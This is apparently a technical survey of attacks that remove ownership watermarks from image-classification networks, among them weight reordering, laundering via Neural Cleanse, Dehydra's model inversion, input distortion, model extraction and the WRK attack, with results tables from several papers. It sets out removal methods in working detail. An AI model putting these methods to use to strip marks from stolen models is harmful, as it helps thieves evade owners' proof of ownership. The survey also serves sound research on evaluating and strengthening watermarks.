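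An owner can give each recipient a copy with a different secret combination of these changes, and later identify a leaked copy by its combination. According to the thesis, a thief who scrambles one symmetry leaves the message intact in the others. A thief who scrambled all of them would presumably erase it without harming the model. The same scrambling could defeat any transformer weight watermark whose reading depends on the exact values in W_Q or W_K.

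NeuralMark, the scheme from *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, keeps the positions of its marked weights secret. This makes the mark harder to overwrite, because the attacker's hash selects mostly different weights. The paper's threat model doesn't include reordering or rescaling.

Secret positions don't protect against reordering, because the attacker doesn't need to know them. Suppose the hash selects the first and third of four weights, and the attacker reverses the order of the units they belong to. The owner still reads the first and third positions, but these now hold what used to be the fourth and second weights. NeuralMark's averaging doesn't solve this, since it combines weights according to their places in the list. The owner would have to realign the model with the original before reading the mark.

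## What defeats watermarks that rely on secret inputs?

Trigger-set watermarks survive reordering a model's neurons and rescaling its weights, so a thief has to change the model's outputs on secret inputs the thief has never seen. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on ordinary images and changes those outputs only as a side effect. A more direct method is to approximate the secret inputs from the model itself, then train the model to produce different outputs for them.

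### How memorised inputs give themselves away

Secret inputs have to be unusual or paired with wrong answers, because otherwise an unmarked model would give the planned answers too. The model can't learn these answers from the ordinary images, so it has to memorise them. Owners encourage this by repeating the secret inputs during training. With two of Adi's 100 trigger images in every batch, a CIFAR-10 network trains on each one ten times as often as on each ordinary photograph.

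In *Neural Dehydration*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) found similar practices in the published code for other schemes. They argue that this memorisation leaves enough information in the model to reconstruct images close to the secret ones. Rough reconstructions can be enough, because a network that has memorised a stamp usually reacts to similar shapes too. *SEW* calls such substitutes "approximate keys".

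Once the attacker has a stand-in for a secret input, training can weaken the watermark directly. Suppose the model assigns the planned answer a probability of 0.99 on the stand-in, and the attacker relabels the stand-in with a class that the model assigns a probability of 0.001. Training on the new label lowers the probability of the planned answer. The gradient for the new class's score is −0.999, about a hundred times larger in magnitude than for an ordinary image that the model classifies correctly with the same confidence.

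### Recovering a stamp

Aiken, Kim and Woo (2020), in *Neural Network Laundering*, built their attack on Neural Cleanse, a defence against backdoors. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest stamp that makes the model give that class to any image carrying it. The search minimises

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|, where x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ.

x is an ordinary image, Δ is the stamp's pattern, and m is a mask that sets how strongly the stamp covers each pixel. The first term is small when the model f assigns the stamped image to class y, and the second keeps the stamp small. Getting a model to classify a car as an aeroplane normally requires changing much of the picture. If the model has memorised a stamp for "aeroplane", a much smaller change is enough, and the search tends to find a pattern similar to that stamp.

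Laundering then compares how strongly each unit activates on images with and without the recovered stamp, and resets the units that activate much more strongly on the stamped ones. Fine-pruning removes units that are inactive on ordinary images, whether or not those units carry the mark. Finally, the attacker retrains the model on stamped images with their correct labels. Unrelated secret images have no correct label, so the attacker also trains the model to assign the recovered pattern to the class that seems least likely to carry the mark.

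The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 after one round. The last column is the threshold that Aiken and colleagues used.

| Watermark | Training data used | Ordinary accuracy | Watermark accuracy after | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped images | 0.6% | 90.24% → 87.65% | 1.4% | 5% |
| Noise | 0.6% | 89.01% → 84.14% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Unrelated images | 0.6% | 89.77% → 85.34% | 16% | 52% |
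| Adi, added after training | 10.8% | 91.55% → 88.25% | 7% | 12% |
| Adi, added during training | 10.8% | 91.85% → 84.73% | 7% | 12% |

The original paper on stamped images reported that the mark kept 99.47% watermark accuracy after 90% pruning, while ordinary accuracy fell from 78.41% to 64.9%. That result gave no indication that a thief with 300 labelled images could remove the same kind of mark while losing less than three points of accuracy. The two experiments used different models, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

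The result for unrelated images is less certain. Each threshold is the highest score that an unmarked model reached during its training, which for these images was 52%. Lukas and colleagues measured a threshold of about 15% for the same scheme, and by that standard the mark would have narrowly survived. The higher threshold is defensible because all the secret images were handwritten 1s, and an unmarked model may well put most of them into one class. In further rounds of laundering, though, this mark's accuracy swung unpredictably, and a thief without the secret images couldn't tell when to stop.

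Removing Adi's mark, when it was embedded from the start of training, lowered the model's accuracy by 7.12 points, more than the usual five-point limit. Aiken and colleagues propose a different standard, under which a laundered model is useless only if the thief could train a better one from scratch on the same data. This is a reasonable standard for a thief with very little data. On CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues found that model extraction with 1,000 images produced copies with less than 49% accuracy.

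The recovered version of one text stamp did not visibly resemble the word, but retraining on it still removed the mark. Aiken and colleagues suspect that the pattern shared enough features with the real stamp to identify the right units and overwrite what they had learned. Laundering works less well on marks without a stamp. When Lu and colleagues used 1,000 images to try to launder ten CIFAR-10 watermarks, only the mark made of stamped images fell below its threshold.

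### Imitating a known scheme

An attacker who knows which scheme the owner used can make better guesses about the secret inputs. Lee and colleagues consider this a fair assumption because an insider could leak the method. Their adaptive attacker uses an autoencoder, a network that normally learns to reproduce its input. Here it learns to turn source images into imitations of the scheme's secret inputs, by minimising

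L = L_ae(x, x′) + λ L_f(y, f(x′)).

The attacker trains an autoencoder to imitate the watermark's secret inputs, using a loss with two terms. The first measures how far the output x′ is from what the watermarking scheme would produce, and the second measures how far the stolen model is from assigning x′ to class y. For Adi's scheme, the source images can be any abstract pictures from the internet. The attacker doesn't know which labels the owner chose for the secret inputs, so they train a separate autoencoder for every class, which took between 3 and 12 minutes each. The attacker then adds the imitations to the fine-tuning data with random wrong labels.

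This attack worked very well against Zhang's noise mark. On CIFAR-10, it left watermark accuracy at 4%, compared with 99% after plain fine-tuning. On traffic signs, it left accuracy at 5.63%, compared with 84.46%. The frontier-stitching mark on TinyImageNet fell to 6% instead of 66%.

Adding the imitations weakened the attack against stamped images. On traffic signs, plain fine-tuning cut the mark to 0.36%, but the adaptive attack left it at 53.96%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 13.20% and 75.20%, although both attacks lowered the model's accuracy by more than five points. Lee and colleagues found that the autoencoder copied random noise well but drew stamps badly. This explains why the imitations didn't help, but it is less clear why they made the attack worse.

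Watermark accuracy was lower under the adaptive attack than under the non-adaptive version for 30 of the 55 models, higher for 17 and the same for 8, though many of the differences were small. Since robustness depends on the most successful attack, a tester should run both versions and report the lower accuracy.

Lee and colleagues also used the imitations in model extraction, to discourage the new model from learning the secret answers. With unrelated images as the secret inputs on CIFAR-10, the new model's watermark accuracy fell from 95.26% to 9.02%. Across all 55 models, the improvement was modest. Plain extraction brought watermark accuracy below 10% within the utility limit for 16 models, and the adaptive version did so for 18.

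### Recovering inputs without knowing the scheme

The attack in *Neural Dehydration*, called Dehydra, works without knowledge of the watermarking scheme. It uses model inversion, which starts from random pixels and adjusts them until the model assigns the image to a chosen class. Many meaningless patterns would meet that condition, so the attack also requires the images to produce typical activations in the network's internal layers.

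Normalisation layers make this possible because they store the average and variance of each unit's output during training. For a batch of reconstructed images B, the attack penalises the difference between the batch's statistics and the stored ones:

R(B) = Σₗ ( ‖μₗ(B) − μₗ‖² + ‖σₗ²(B) − σₗ²‖² ).

Here μₗ and σₗ² are the stored averages and variances for layer l. The secret inputs contributed to these values during training, and repeating them often increased their influence. Minimising the penalty therefore makes the reconstructions more like the secret inputs as well as more like ordinary images. The reconstructions for one scheme contained white patches like those in its secret images, and those for Adi's scheme had coloured fringes.

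In the basic version, the attacker reconstructs images for every class and trains the model to spread its predictions evenly across the classes for these images, while using a small set of ordinary images to preserve its performance. This removes most marks but lowers accuracy, because the reconstructions also contain features the model needs for its ordinary task. Lu and colleagues added two steps to limit the drop in accuracy.

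The attack first checks whether the secret inputs are all meant to get the same label. If they are, that class contains its ordinary images plus a varied set of secret ones that appeared unusually often in training, so the model's answers for it should be harder to disturb. To test this, the attack adds random noise to the reconstructed images and to the model's weights, then measures how often the images in each class keep their label. If one class is much more stable than the rest, the attacker unlearns only the reconstructions for that class.

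The test worked well in repeated trials. Lu and colleagues trained ten marked models for each scheme on each dataset, with different target classes. For schemes with one shared answer, the target class was always the most stable. Wrongly detecting a shared answer does more harm than missing one. When they deliberately treated Adi's mark on CIFAR-10 as if it had one shared answer, almost all of the mark survived.

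In the second step, the attacker splits each class's reconstructions in half. The half that most strongly activates the units typical of the batch substitutes for ordinary images. The other half substitutes for the secret inputs, and the attacker trains the model to give those images a different answer. For marks with a shared answer, the ordinary substitutes keep their label and help preserve accuracy, so the attack needs no real images.

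Removing the watermark depends on how well the attacker reconstructs the secret inputs. When Lu and colleagues used Neural Cleanse for the recovery step, Adi's mark kept a watermark accuracy of about 88%, compared with 12% when they used their own recovery method. But the attacker doesn't have to reconstruct every secret input. On CIFAR-10, unlearning 125 reconstructions removed a mark that the owner had embedded with 500 secret images.

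### Ten watermarks and six earlier attacks

Lu and colleagues tested Dehydra on ten schemes and three datasets, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and compared it with six earlier attacks, including pruning, fine-pruning, laundering and three kinds of fine-tuning. The table covers the CIFAR-10 models when the attacker has 1,000 labelled images, or 2% of the training set. The fine-tuning column shows results for the version that starts at a high learning rate, as REFIT does. Each cell in the last three columns gives ordinary accuracy, then watermark accuracy. The paper rescales watermark accuracy so that every threshold becomes 50%, but the table shows the figures converted back to their original scale.

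| Watermark | Accuracy before | Threshold | Fine-pruning | Fine-tuning | Dehydra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped images | 93.8% | 10% | 86.4% / 1% | 85.5% / 4% | 93.1% / 3% |
| Noise | 94.1% | 47% | 87.4% / 65% | 85.1% / 84% | 93.1% / 0% |
| Unrelated images | 93.7% | 9% | 85.9% / 14% | 84.6% / 4% | 92.7% / 0% |
| Piracy-resistant | 93.3% | 20% | 69.5% / 0% | 66.1% / 5% | 91.4% / 6% |
| Entangled | 94.0% | 4.5% | 88.9% / 43% | 86.9% / 64% | 93.3% / 0% |
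| Adi | 93.9% | 14% | 85.4% / 31% | 85.0% / 25% | 86.0% / 13% |
| Frontier stitching | 93.0% | 21% | 87.3% / 69% | 90.4% / 99% | 88.1% / 12% |
| Exponential weighting | 92.9% | 13% | 87.6% / 71% | 90.1% / 98% | 88.2% / 7% |
| Hidden logo | 91.2% | 15% | 77.0% / 21% | 79.9% / 23% | 90.1% / 8% |
| Signature pixels | 94.0% | 14% | 87.3% / 33% | 85.8% / 26% | 88.5% / 9% |

Dehydra brought all ten marks below their thresholds. Lu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model keeps 90% of its original accuracy, which for Adi's model allows a loss of 9.4 points. They chose this loose standard because their attacker has little data. Under a five-point limit, Dehydra would succeed against eight of the ten, failing on Adi's mark and the signature pixels.

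Fine-tuning removed two marks and fine-pruning removed one by the looser standard, but neither removed any under the five-point limit. These results are consistent with REFIT's, because REFIT's attacker usually had at least 10,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, ten times as many as here. The comparison shows that recovering the secret inputs greatly reduces the data a thief needs, and that surviving fine-tuning with 1,000 images is little evidence that a mark would survive other attacks with the same images.

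Pruning needs no data, so Lu and colleagues compared it with the version of Dehydra that uses none. They tested both on the five marks in the top half of the table, which each have one shared answer. Pruning 80% of the weights left the entangled mark at 100% and the stamped images at about 61%. It erased the unrelated and piracy-resistant marks, but reduced ordinary accuracy to 78.7% and 41.9% respectively. Only the noise mark fell below its threshold with an acceptable accuracy loss, 3.4 points. Dehydra removed all five marks with accuracy losses of 3.3 to 5.5 points.

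An attacker with 2,000 unlabelled CIFAR-100 images brought nine of the ten watermarks in the CIFAR-10 models below their thresholds. Only the watermark based on Adi's abstract images stayed above its threshold, at about 31%. A more recent removal attack, in *Class-feature Watermark* (2025), uses a similarly small amount of data, 5% of CIFAR-10.

The attack in *Neural Dehydration* erases all ten watermarks only on CIFAR-10, although the paper's abstract does not mention this limit. On CIFAR-100, with 1,000 labelled images, seven of the ten stayed above their thresholds. Adi's mark kept about 22% watermark accuracy against a threshold of 1.8%, which would still be overwhelming evidence of copying. The model also lost 10.8 points of accuracy. On handwritten digits, four marks kept between 3% and 8% watermark accuracy, slightly above thresholds of less than 1%.

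Lee and colleagues earlier recommended giving all the secret inputs the same answer, but a shared answer is a weakness against Dehydra. On CIFAR-10, the attacker lost between 0.7 and 1.9 points when removing the five marks with a shared answer, and between 4.7 and 7.9 points when removing four of the other five. The attacker lost only 1.1 points on the fifth, the hidden logo, but it may not be a real exception. The paper lists it among the schemes with separate answers, although its appendix describes a single shared one.

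Lu and colleagues also looked for ways to resist the attack. An owner can add 200 decoy images with one shared label to a mark that otherwise uses separate labels. This misled the detection step and left the original marks almost intact, but lowered accuracy by about three points. An attacker who suspected the decoys could also skip detection and unlearn the reconstructions for every class. Training with differential privacy, which adds noise to the gradients to limit what the model memorises, also made the marks harder to remove. At the strongest setting, though, the marked models were only 53% to 57% accurate before any attack.

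### Changing the inputs as well as the model

A thief who runs a stolen model as an online service can also alter each picture before the model sees it. *Fine-tuning Is Not Enough* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses this to exploit another consequence of memorisation. A model learns to recognise a car from thousands of different photographs, so it can usually still recognise one after a slight distortion. But it learns the planned answer to a secret image from very few examples, and that answer often contradicts what the picture shows, so a small change can be enough to stop the model from giving it.

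The attack resizes each incoming picture, alters some rows and columns of pixels, and slightly warps the result. It also fine-tunes the stolen model on pictures distorted in the same way, using only the model's own labels, which helps recover the ordinary accuracy lost to the distortions. The table shows CIFAR-10 results with unlabelled images resembling the original training data. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then watermark accuracy.

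| Watermark | Accuracy before | Threshold | Fine-tuning only | Input changes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier stitching | 92% | 60% | 91% / 100% | 82% / 43% | 89% / 34% |
| Patch | 93% | 20% | 92% / 94% | 85% / 9% | 91% / 1% |
| Stamped text | 94% | 20% | 92% / 100% | 84% / 11% | 91% / 5% |
| Unrelated images | 92% | 20% | 91% / 70% | 82% / 6% | 89% / 4% |

The input changes alone took every mark below its threshold but lowered ordinary accuracy by 8 to 10 points. Adding fine-tuning reduced the loss to 2 or 3 points. The combined attack still removed all four marks when it used unlabelled images from a different dataset, with a loss of 4 or 5 points. The watermark accuracies are the lowest of five runs, while the ordinary accuracies are averages. This makes the attack look somewhat stronger, although Guo and colleagues say that average watermark accuracies lead to the same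 conclusion.

The paper's title is accurate for the fine-tuning in this experiment, which ran for ten epochs on labels from the stolen model. However, REFIT removed similar watermarks by fine-tuning alone. Guo and colleagues object that REFIT's attacker needs to know the type of watermark to choose the learning rate, but this objection applies only to REFIT's best published figures.

Distorting the inputs only hides the watermark. The thief's service applies the distortions in a separate step, so an owner who obtained the model file through a lawsuit could query the model without them. Guo and colleagues report watermark accuracy for the combined attack only on distorted secret inputs, so their results don't show how much of the watermark the fine-tuning erased from the model.

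They also propose training the model on distorted copies of the secret inputs as a defence. When the owner used the same distortions as the attacker, watermark accuracy under attack stayed between 94% and 100% on both CIFAR datasets. Training with rotation alone worked much less well, leaving accuracy at 23% for the patch mark on CIFAR-10 and 15% for the stamped text.

This defence may make other attacks easier. If a model gives the planned answer to many distorted versions of a secret input, more inputs work as approximate keys, and attacks like laundering and Dehydra need only one that is close enough. Aiken and colleagues recommend the opposite property, specificity, which means that retraining erases a mark only if the training images closely resemble the real secret inputs. Guo and colleagues tested their defence only against the input changes and left attacks designed to defeat it for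 future work.

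## What happens when many schemes face the same set of attacks?

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because each paper uses its own models, attacks and thresholds. Lukas and colleagues removed most of these differences by implementing eleven schemes in one toolkit and running the same list of attacks against them. Lee and colleagues did the same for eleven trigger-set schemes, six of which Lukas and colleagues also tested.

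### Eleven watermarks under one set of rules

The eleven schemes in the study by Lukas and colleagues include Adi's abstract images, Zhang's three schemes, frontier stitching, BlackMarks and the entangled watermark. Another three, Uchida's scheme, DeepMarks and DeepSigns, are weight watermarks. The last scheme, DAWN, gives false answers to 1% or 2% of the queries that customers send. A thief who trains a copy on the answers learns the false ones too, and the owner later uses the queries that received them as the secret inputs. Because DAWN doesn't change the model itself, it gives no protection against a thief who takes the model file.

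The tests used 29 attack methods in three classes. Some alter the inputs, for example by blurring or compressing each picture before it reaches the model. Others modify the stolen model, as pruning and fine-tuning do. The third class is model extraction. Many of the methods came from other areas of research, and nobody had tried them on watermarks before.

The owner's models had an accuracy of 94.20% on CIFAR-10 and 75.48% on ImageNet. Attackers who modified a model had a third of the training images, while those who extracted a model had all the images but no labels. An attack succeeded if it removed the watermark without exceeding the five-point limit on utility loss.

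A scheme's inventors can always object that the testers chose poor settings for it. To prevent this, Lukas and colleagues let both the owner and the attacker choose from several settings. Suppose the best successful attack leaves a model with 93% accuracy under the owner's setting A and 90% under setting B. The owner then picks B, which makes theft less rewarding. A scheme counts as robust if at least one of the owner's settings defeats every attack.

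None of the eleven schemes was robust. On CIFAR-10, an attacker could remove any of the watermarks while losing less than one point of accuracy, so every scheme would have failed even with a one-point limit on accuracy loss. On ImageNet, removing the entangled watermark lowered accuracy by three points, and removing any of the others lowered it by at most two.

No single attack from the literature removed every mark. Altering the inputs often lowered watermark accuracy, but usually not below the threshold. Attacks that modify the model removed every mark except the entangled one on ImageNet, although different marks needed different attacks. For example, only weight shifting removed Uchida's mark.

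An attack that worked in one paper didn't always work in the common test either. The penalty-based attack by Shafieinejad and colleagues had removed Zhang's noise mark from their own CIFAR-10 model. In the common test, it removed Adi's mark on both datasets but didn't remove the noise mark on either.

### Copying the answers without the mark

Extraction was the most effective type of attack. In its simplest form, which Lukas and colleagues call retraining, the thief runs unlabelled images through the stolen model and records the probability it gives each class. The thief then trains a new network from scratch to reproduce those probabilities.

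In *Reliable Model Watermarking*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues attribute extraction's success at removing watermarks to the fact that the thief's images usually don't include the secret inputs. Suppose a model multiplies three input numbers by the weights 2, −1 and 5 and adds the results. If the third number is zero in all the thief's queries, the thief can learn the weights 2 and −1 from the outputs, but not the 5. The copy's third weight therefore stays at its starting value, say 0.1. On the secret input (0, 0, 1), the original outputs 5 and the copy outputs 0.1, so the copy doesn't carry the watermark even though it matches the original on every input the thief cares about.

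If the secret input is (3, 1, 0) instead, the original and the copy both output 3 × 2 − 1 = 5. The thief can't reproduce the ordinary outputs without reproducing this one. An owner who wants the mark to survive extraction therefore has to make it depend on the same parts of the model as the ordinary task.

Jia and colleagues designed the entangled watermark to survive extraction by adding a term to the training loss. In the CIFAR-10 version that Lukas and colleagues tested, the secret inputs are pictures of deer with a black square of 3 × 3 pixels, which the network is trained to label "frog". The extra term pushes the network's internal representations of the marked deer and ordinary training images close together, instead of into separate clusters. A copy that learns to recognise frogs from the original's answers should then tend to label the marked deer as frogs too.

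Weight watermarks have no such defence, because the new network starts from its own random weights. If it also has a different architecture, the owner's secret matrix may not fit the layer it must be applied to.

Transfer learning is a form of extraction that starts from a network someone else has trained for another task. Lukas and colleagues used an image classifier Google published in 2017. They replaced its output layer, trained only that layer for 300 batches, then trained the whole network for five epochs on the stolen model's answers. The table shows where three kinds of extraction removed each mark.

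| Watermark | Retraining | Retraining with another architecture | Transfer learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped images, unrelated images, Adi | Both datasets | Both datasets | Both datasets |
| Uchida, DeepMarks, DeepSigns | Both datasets | Both datasets | Both datasets |
| Noise | Both datasets | Both datasets | CIFAR-10 only |
| BlackMarks | Both datasets | CIFAR-10 only | CIFAR-10 only |
| Frontier stitching | CIFAR-10 only | CIFAR-10 only | Both datasets |
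| Entangled | Neither | CIFAR-10 only | Both datasets |
| DAWN | ImageNet only | ImageNet only | ImageNet only |

On both datasets, the entangled watermark survived retraining, as its inventors intended, but transfer learning removed it. Lukas and colleagues suggest that the mark sits in low-level features, the simple patterns that a network's early layers detect. A pre-trained network already has its own low-level features, so it doesn't have to learn them from the stolen model's answers, as a network trained from scratch does.

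Defeating DAWN required an attack designed for it. The thief queries the model with three slightly different versions of each picture, such as different crops, and averages the answers. If DAWN gives a false answer for one version, it will probably give true answers for the other two.

The paper's text conflicts with its table in two places. The text describes BlackMarks as robust to retraining, and it calls transfer learning a "dominant" attack on CIFAR-10, meaning one that removes every mark. In the table, transfer learning removed ten of the eleven marks on CIFAR-10, all except DAWN.

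Lukas and colleagues also ran attacks one after another. Label smoothing trains a model to give less confident answers by mixing each answer with an even spread over all the classes. With ten classes and a weight of 0.3 on the even spread, the predicted class gets 0.73 and each of the others gets 0.03. Transfer learning combined with label smoothing removed all eleven marks on both datasets, so a thief who uses this combination doesn't need to know which scheme the owner chose.

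### Is extraction too expensive to matter?

Some inventors of watermarks, including Adi and colleagues, assume the attacker has limited computing power. Lukas and colleagues reject this assumption because computing is cheap. Training their ImageNet model from scratch took about 100 hours on one rented graphics processor, or $43 at $0.43 an hour. Transfer learning took 23 hours, or about $10.

These prices also weaken the case for theft, since a thief who could train the model honestly for $43 would save only $33 by stealing it. The thief mainly gains the owner's labels, because the stolen model can label any number of new images for free.

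The objection is stronger for images, which the thief still needs. A successful attack on ImageNet needed at least 500,000 unlabelled images, about 40% of the training set. With more than 250,000 images, transfer learning was no more accurate than retraining from scratch, although it was still much faster. On CIFAR-10, transfer learning needed about 5,000 images, while retraining needed about 20,000.

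The images also have to resemble the owner's. Lukas and colleagues trained copies from scratch on images from Open Images, a large general collection. On CIFAR-10 almost all the watermarks survived, and on ImageNet the copies were too inaccurate to be useful. Lee and colleagues tried extraction using only images from another dataset and half of the test images. Accuracy fell so much on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet that they judged extraction ineffective against models with many classes.

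Extraction is therefore a realistic threat from someone who has plenty of suitable pictures but can't label them. For example, they may have many hospital scans but few expert diagnoses. Extraction is much less of a threat where suitable pictures are hard to get.

Pre-trained networks may reduce how much data a thief needs, and Lukas and colleagues point out that anyone can download them for free. But a better starting network also helps an honest competitor train a good model from a few labelled images, so it doesn't necessarily make stealing more attractive.

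The eleven schemes are vulnerable even though the attacks require data. Attackers who modified the stolen model removed every watermark except the entangled one on ImageNet, using only a third of the training images.

### How a threshold of 80% changes the count

The overall results from Lee and colleagues, which cover the six existing attacks and three adaptive ones, look just as bad for watermarks. Every scheme failed against at least two of the existing attacks and two of the adaptive ones on at least one dataset. Six of the eleven schemes failed against attacks that their inventors had already tested.

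For fine-tuning, pruning and extraction, however, a mark counts as lost in the tally once watermark accuracy drops below 80%. The chance-based threshold for 100 secret inputs and ten classes is only about 15%, so many of these "lost" marks would still have been enough to identify the thief.

In the tally, all nine attacks defeated Adi's mark on the handwritten-digit classifier, the worst result for any of the 55 models. The table shows how much of the mark remained after the attacks that try to remove it.

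| Attack | Watermark accuracy after ordinary version | After adaptive version |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 51% | 45% |
| Model extraction | 41% | 39% |
| Pruning | 73% | 78% |

All six results are far above the 15% threshold. In the piracy and ambiguity attacks, the thief also obtained a rival set of secret inputs, but the owner's watermark accuracy was still 28% and 41%.

The remaining attack is evasion, in which the thief tries to detect the secret inputs. Lee and colleagues trained autoencoders to reproduce ordinary images, then flagged any image that the autoencoders reproduced badly. On the digit classifier, this separated Adi's abstract pictures from ordinary images with 99.5% accuracy. If the thief catches 99 of the 100 secret inputs and answers those at random, the owner sees about 11 planned answers, which is too few. By the chance-based threshold, one of the nine attacks therefore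 defeated the mark.

The threshold for evasion is also a problem. The tally counts evasion as successful when the detector is right at least 85% of the time on an equal mix of secret and ordinary images, which it was for 38 of the 55 models. If a detector is right 85% of the time and all its mistakes are missed secret images, it catches 70 out of every 100. The 30 it misses get their planned answers, and about 7 of the 70 random answers are right by luck, so the owner still sees the planned answer for about 37% of the secret images.

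For other schemes, the choice of threshold hardly matters. After extraction, the exponential-weighting mark scored between 0% and 2% on digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, and DeepSigns scored between 3% and 10%, too low to pass any reasonable threshold. Across all 55 models, ordinary extraction succeeded against 26 with a threshold of 80%, 16 with a threshold of 10%, and about 17 with a threshold calculated by hand for each dataset.

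A lower threshold also makes little difference to the results for Zhang's unrelated images, which Lee and colleagues judged the most robust of the eleven schemes. The images withstood ordinary fine-tuning and extraction even at an 80% threshold, but evasion and piracy attacks defeated them. One of the piracy successes is doubtful because, on traffic signs, the thief's secret inputs scored 98% but the owner's still scored 61%.

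The entangled watermark shows why a threshold has to come from unmarked models. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, it scored 15.54% on CIFAR-10 before any attack. That score is good evidence by the 5.2% threshold that Lukas and colleagues measured for their version. But in *Class-feature Watermark*, a 2025 comparison, unmarked models scored 17.5% on average, which would make a score of 15.54% worthless as evidence.

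Extraction then raised the score from 15.54% to 52.02%. An extracted copy can hardly carry the watermark more strongly than the original model does, so much of that score presumably doesn't come from the watermark.

### Comparisons since 2024

Both studies tested schemes from 2017 to 2021. Since then, more researchers have designed their watermarks to survive extraction, and some test what happens when a thief then attacks the extracted copy. *DeepTracer*, for example, extracts a copy from the marked model and then fine-tunes, prunes or quantises it.

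Some of the newer extraction tests also produce copies that a thief could use. Yang and colleagues' copies were too inaccurate on the image datasets described earlier to be good evidence about real theft, but they also tested their scheme on other tasks, including classifying film reviews. On the five tasks scored by percentage accuracy, the copies were only 1.8 to 3.6 points less accurate than the marked models, and their watermark accuracy was at least 72.70%. Embedding the watermark had already lowered the marked models' accuracy by 1.3 to 4.8 points.

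The newer comparisons cover fewer schemes than the two older studies. *Class-feature Watermark* compares four marks used or proposed against extraction: the entangled watermark, a margin-based one, MEA-Defender, and the Blend backdoor. It applies two extraction methods, each with 25,000 queries on CIFAR-10, and nine methods for removing a mark from a stolen model. The attacker in the removal tests has 5% of the training data.

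The table shows watermark accuracy for unmarked models, for extracted copies, and for marked models after two of the removal attacks. An unmarked model has an ordinary accuracy of 93.55%.

| Watermark | Ordinary accuracy of marked model | Unmarked model | Extracted copies | Fine-pruning | WRK, a new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled | 91.98% | 17.5% | 99% | 99.99% | about 9% |
| Margin-based | 73.77% | 10% | 10% | 80% | 4% |
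| MEA-Defender | 85.93% | 1.0% | 99% | 89.5% | 7.6% |
| Blend | 93.55% | 1.5% | 39% to 43% | 89.1% | 9.8% |

Two of the marks passed to the copies almost completely. With the better extraction method, the copy of the entangled model lost less than three points of accuracy, so the theft was realistic. These two marks survived extraction clearly better than the older trigger-set marks, most of which it had removed. It is still unclear whether the entangled mark would survive transfer learning, which had removed it in the earlier study.

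This durability has drawbacks. MEA-Defender lowered ordinary accuracy by almost 8 points and the margin-based mark lowered it by almost 20, whereas most of the schemes in the study by Lukas and colleagues lowered it by about one. Zhu and colleagues argue that marks of this kind resist removal largely because they distort the model's decisions around the secret inputs. An attacker can exploit these distortions to fool the model with slightly altered images. Zhu and colleagues propose using secret inputs that unmarked models get wrong and training the marked model to answer them correctly, so that it doesn't have to memorise errors.

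None of the eight older removal methods defeated all four marks. Fine-pruning was particularly weak, leaving every mark with at least 80% watermark accuracy. *Class-feature Watermark* attributes this to entanglement, in which the mark and the ordinary task use the same features, so methods that target a separate backdoor have little to remove.

Its own attack, WRK, works without finding the trigger. Three of the four marks use ordinary images that the owner has altered and relabeled, while the margin-based one relies on wrong labels alone. WRK adds strong noise, chosen to mislead the model, to a small set of ordinary images, gives them random labels, and includes them in the fine-tuning data. This disturbs the model's decisions in the regions where altered images are likely to lie. WRK also resets the output layer and discourages the model from returning to its old weights. On the entangled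 mark, WRK cut watermark accuracy by about 91 points and ordinary accuracy by 0.54 points.

The paper states that WRK brought every mark below the level of unmarked models, but its figures support this for only two of the four marks. MEA-Defender stayed at 7.6%, compared with 1.0% for unmarked models, and Blend stayed at 9.8%, compared with 1.5%. If the owner had 100 independent secret inputs, the detection thresholds would be about 2.6% and 3.6%, and both marks would still be detectable. Inputs that share an answer may need a higher threshold, so detection isn't certain.

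Detection thresholds remain a general weak point. *ChainMarks* (2025) argues that vague criteria for deciding whether a watermark is present make it easier to remove watermarks and falsely claim ownership. It proposes estimating the threshold by simulation, accounting for how often a particular model gives each answer.

*Class-feature Watermark* also proposes a scheme meant to withstand WRK. The owner collects pictures from several unrelated categories and trains the model to treat them all as one class. Because these secret inputs are not altered versions of ordinary images, WRK has no obvious region to disturb. The images tend to stay together even when an attack changes their label, so the owner checks for the watermark by counting how many get either the planned label or one particular substitute.

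After extraction followed by WRK, this count was between 65% and 89% across five tasks, compared with 7% to 15% for unmarked models. (The abstract gives a minimum of 70.15%, but one result in the paper's table is 64.67%.) This is a harder test than most new schemes face. But WRK targets marks made from altered ordinary images, so an attacker who knew about the new scheme would presumably choose a different attack.

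The scheme's design experiments also suggest that entanglement only partly explains survival. The paper measures entanglement on a scale from 0 to 1, by how closely the average internal response to secret inputs matches the response to ordinary ones. Raising it from 0.19 to 0.92 increased watermark accuracy in the copies from 57% to 92%. But another version with an entanglement of only 0.04 still reached 69%. It was trained to keep the secret images close together, which evidently also helps.

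### Marks that come back

*Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Heng and colleagues, 2025) compares five ways of training a trigger-set watermark into CIFAR-10 models, including Adi's method, the entangled watermark and a "certified" method, which guarantees that the mark survives any sufficiently small change to the weights. Unlike most earlier studies, it separates the training method from the choice of secret inputs. It tests each method using noise, stamped text, unrelated pictures and images altered to mislead the model as the inputs.

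All five methods lost watermark accuracy under fine-tuning at three learning rates, and none was consistently the best. After extraction from a standard image classifier, accuracy depended heavily on the type of secret input. No method kept more than 8.5% with stamped text, but with unrelated pictures they kept between 18% and 69%. The entangled method did best, with 65% to 69% on every type of input except stamped text. A training method may therefore be robust with only some kinds of secret input.

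They also found that fine-tuning can hide a mark without erasing it. After fine-tuning weakened the marks, they retrained the models for 30 epochs on the owner's original training images, without the secret inputs. Watermark accuracy sometimes rose again, in some cases to 100%. The recovery was clearest for marks that used unrelated pictures and after fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate. Marks that used stamped text sometimes became even weaker.

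Ngo and colleagues attribute this to how far the weights have moved. Gentle fine-tuning leaves them near the original solution, which fitted both the ordinary images and the secret ones. Training on the original images moves them back towards that solution, and the secret answers return as a side effect. An extracted copy reached its own solution from a different starting point, and retraining did not restore the mark in any of the copies.

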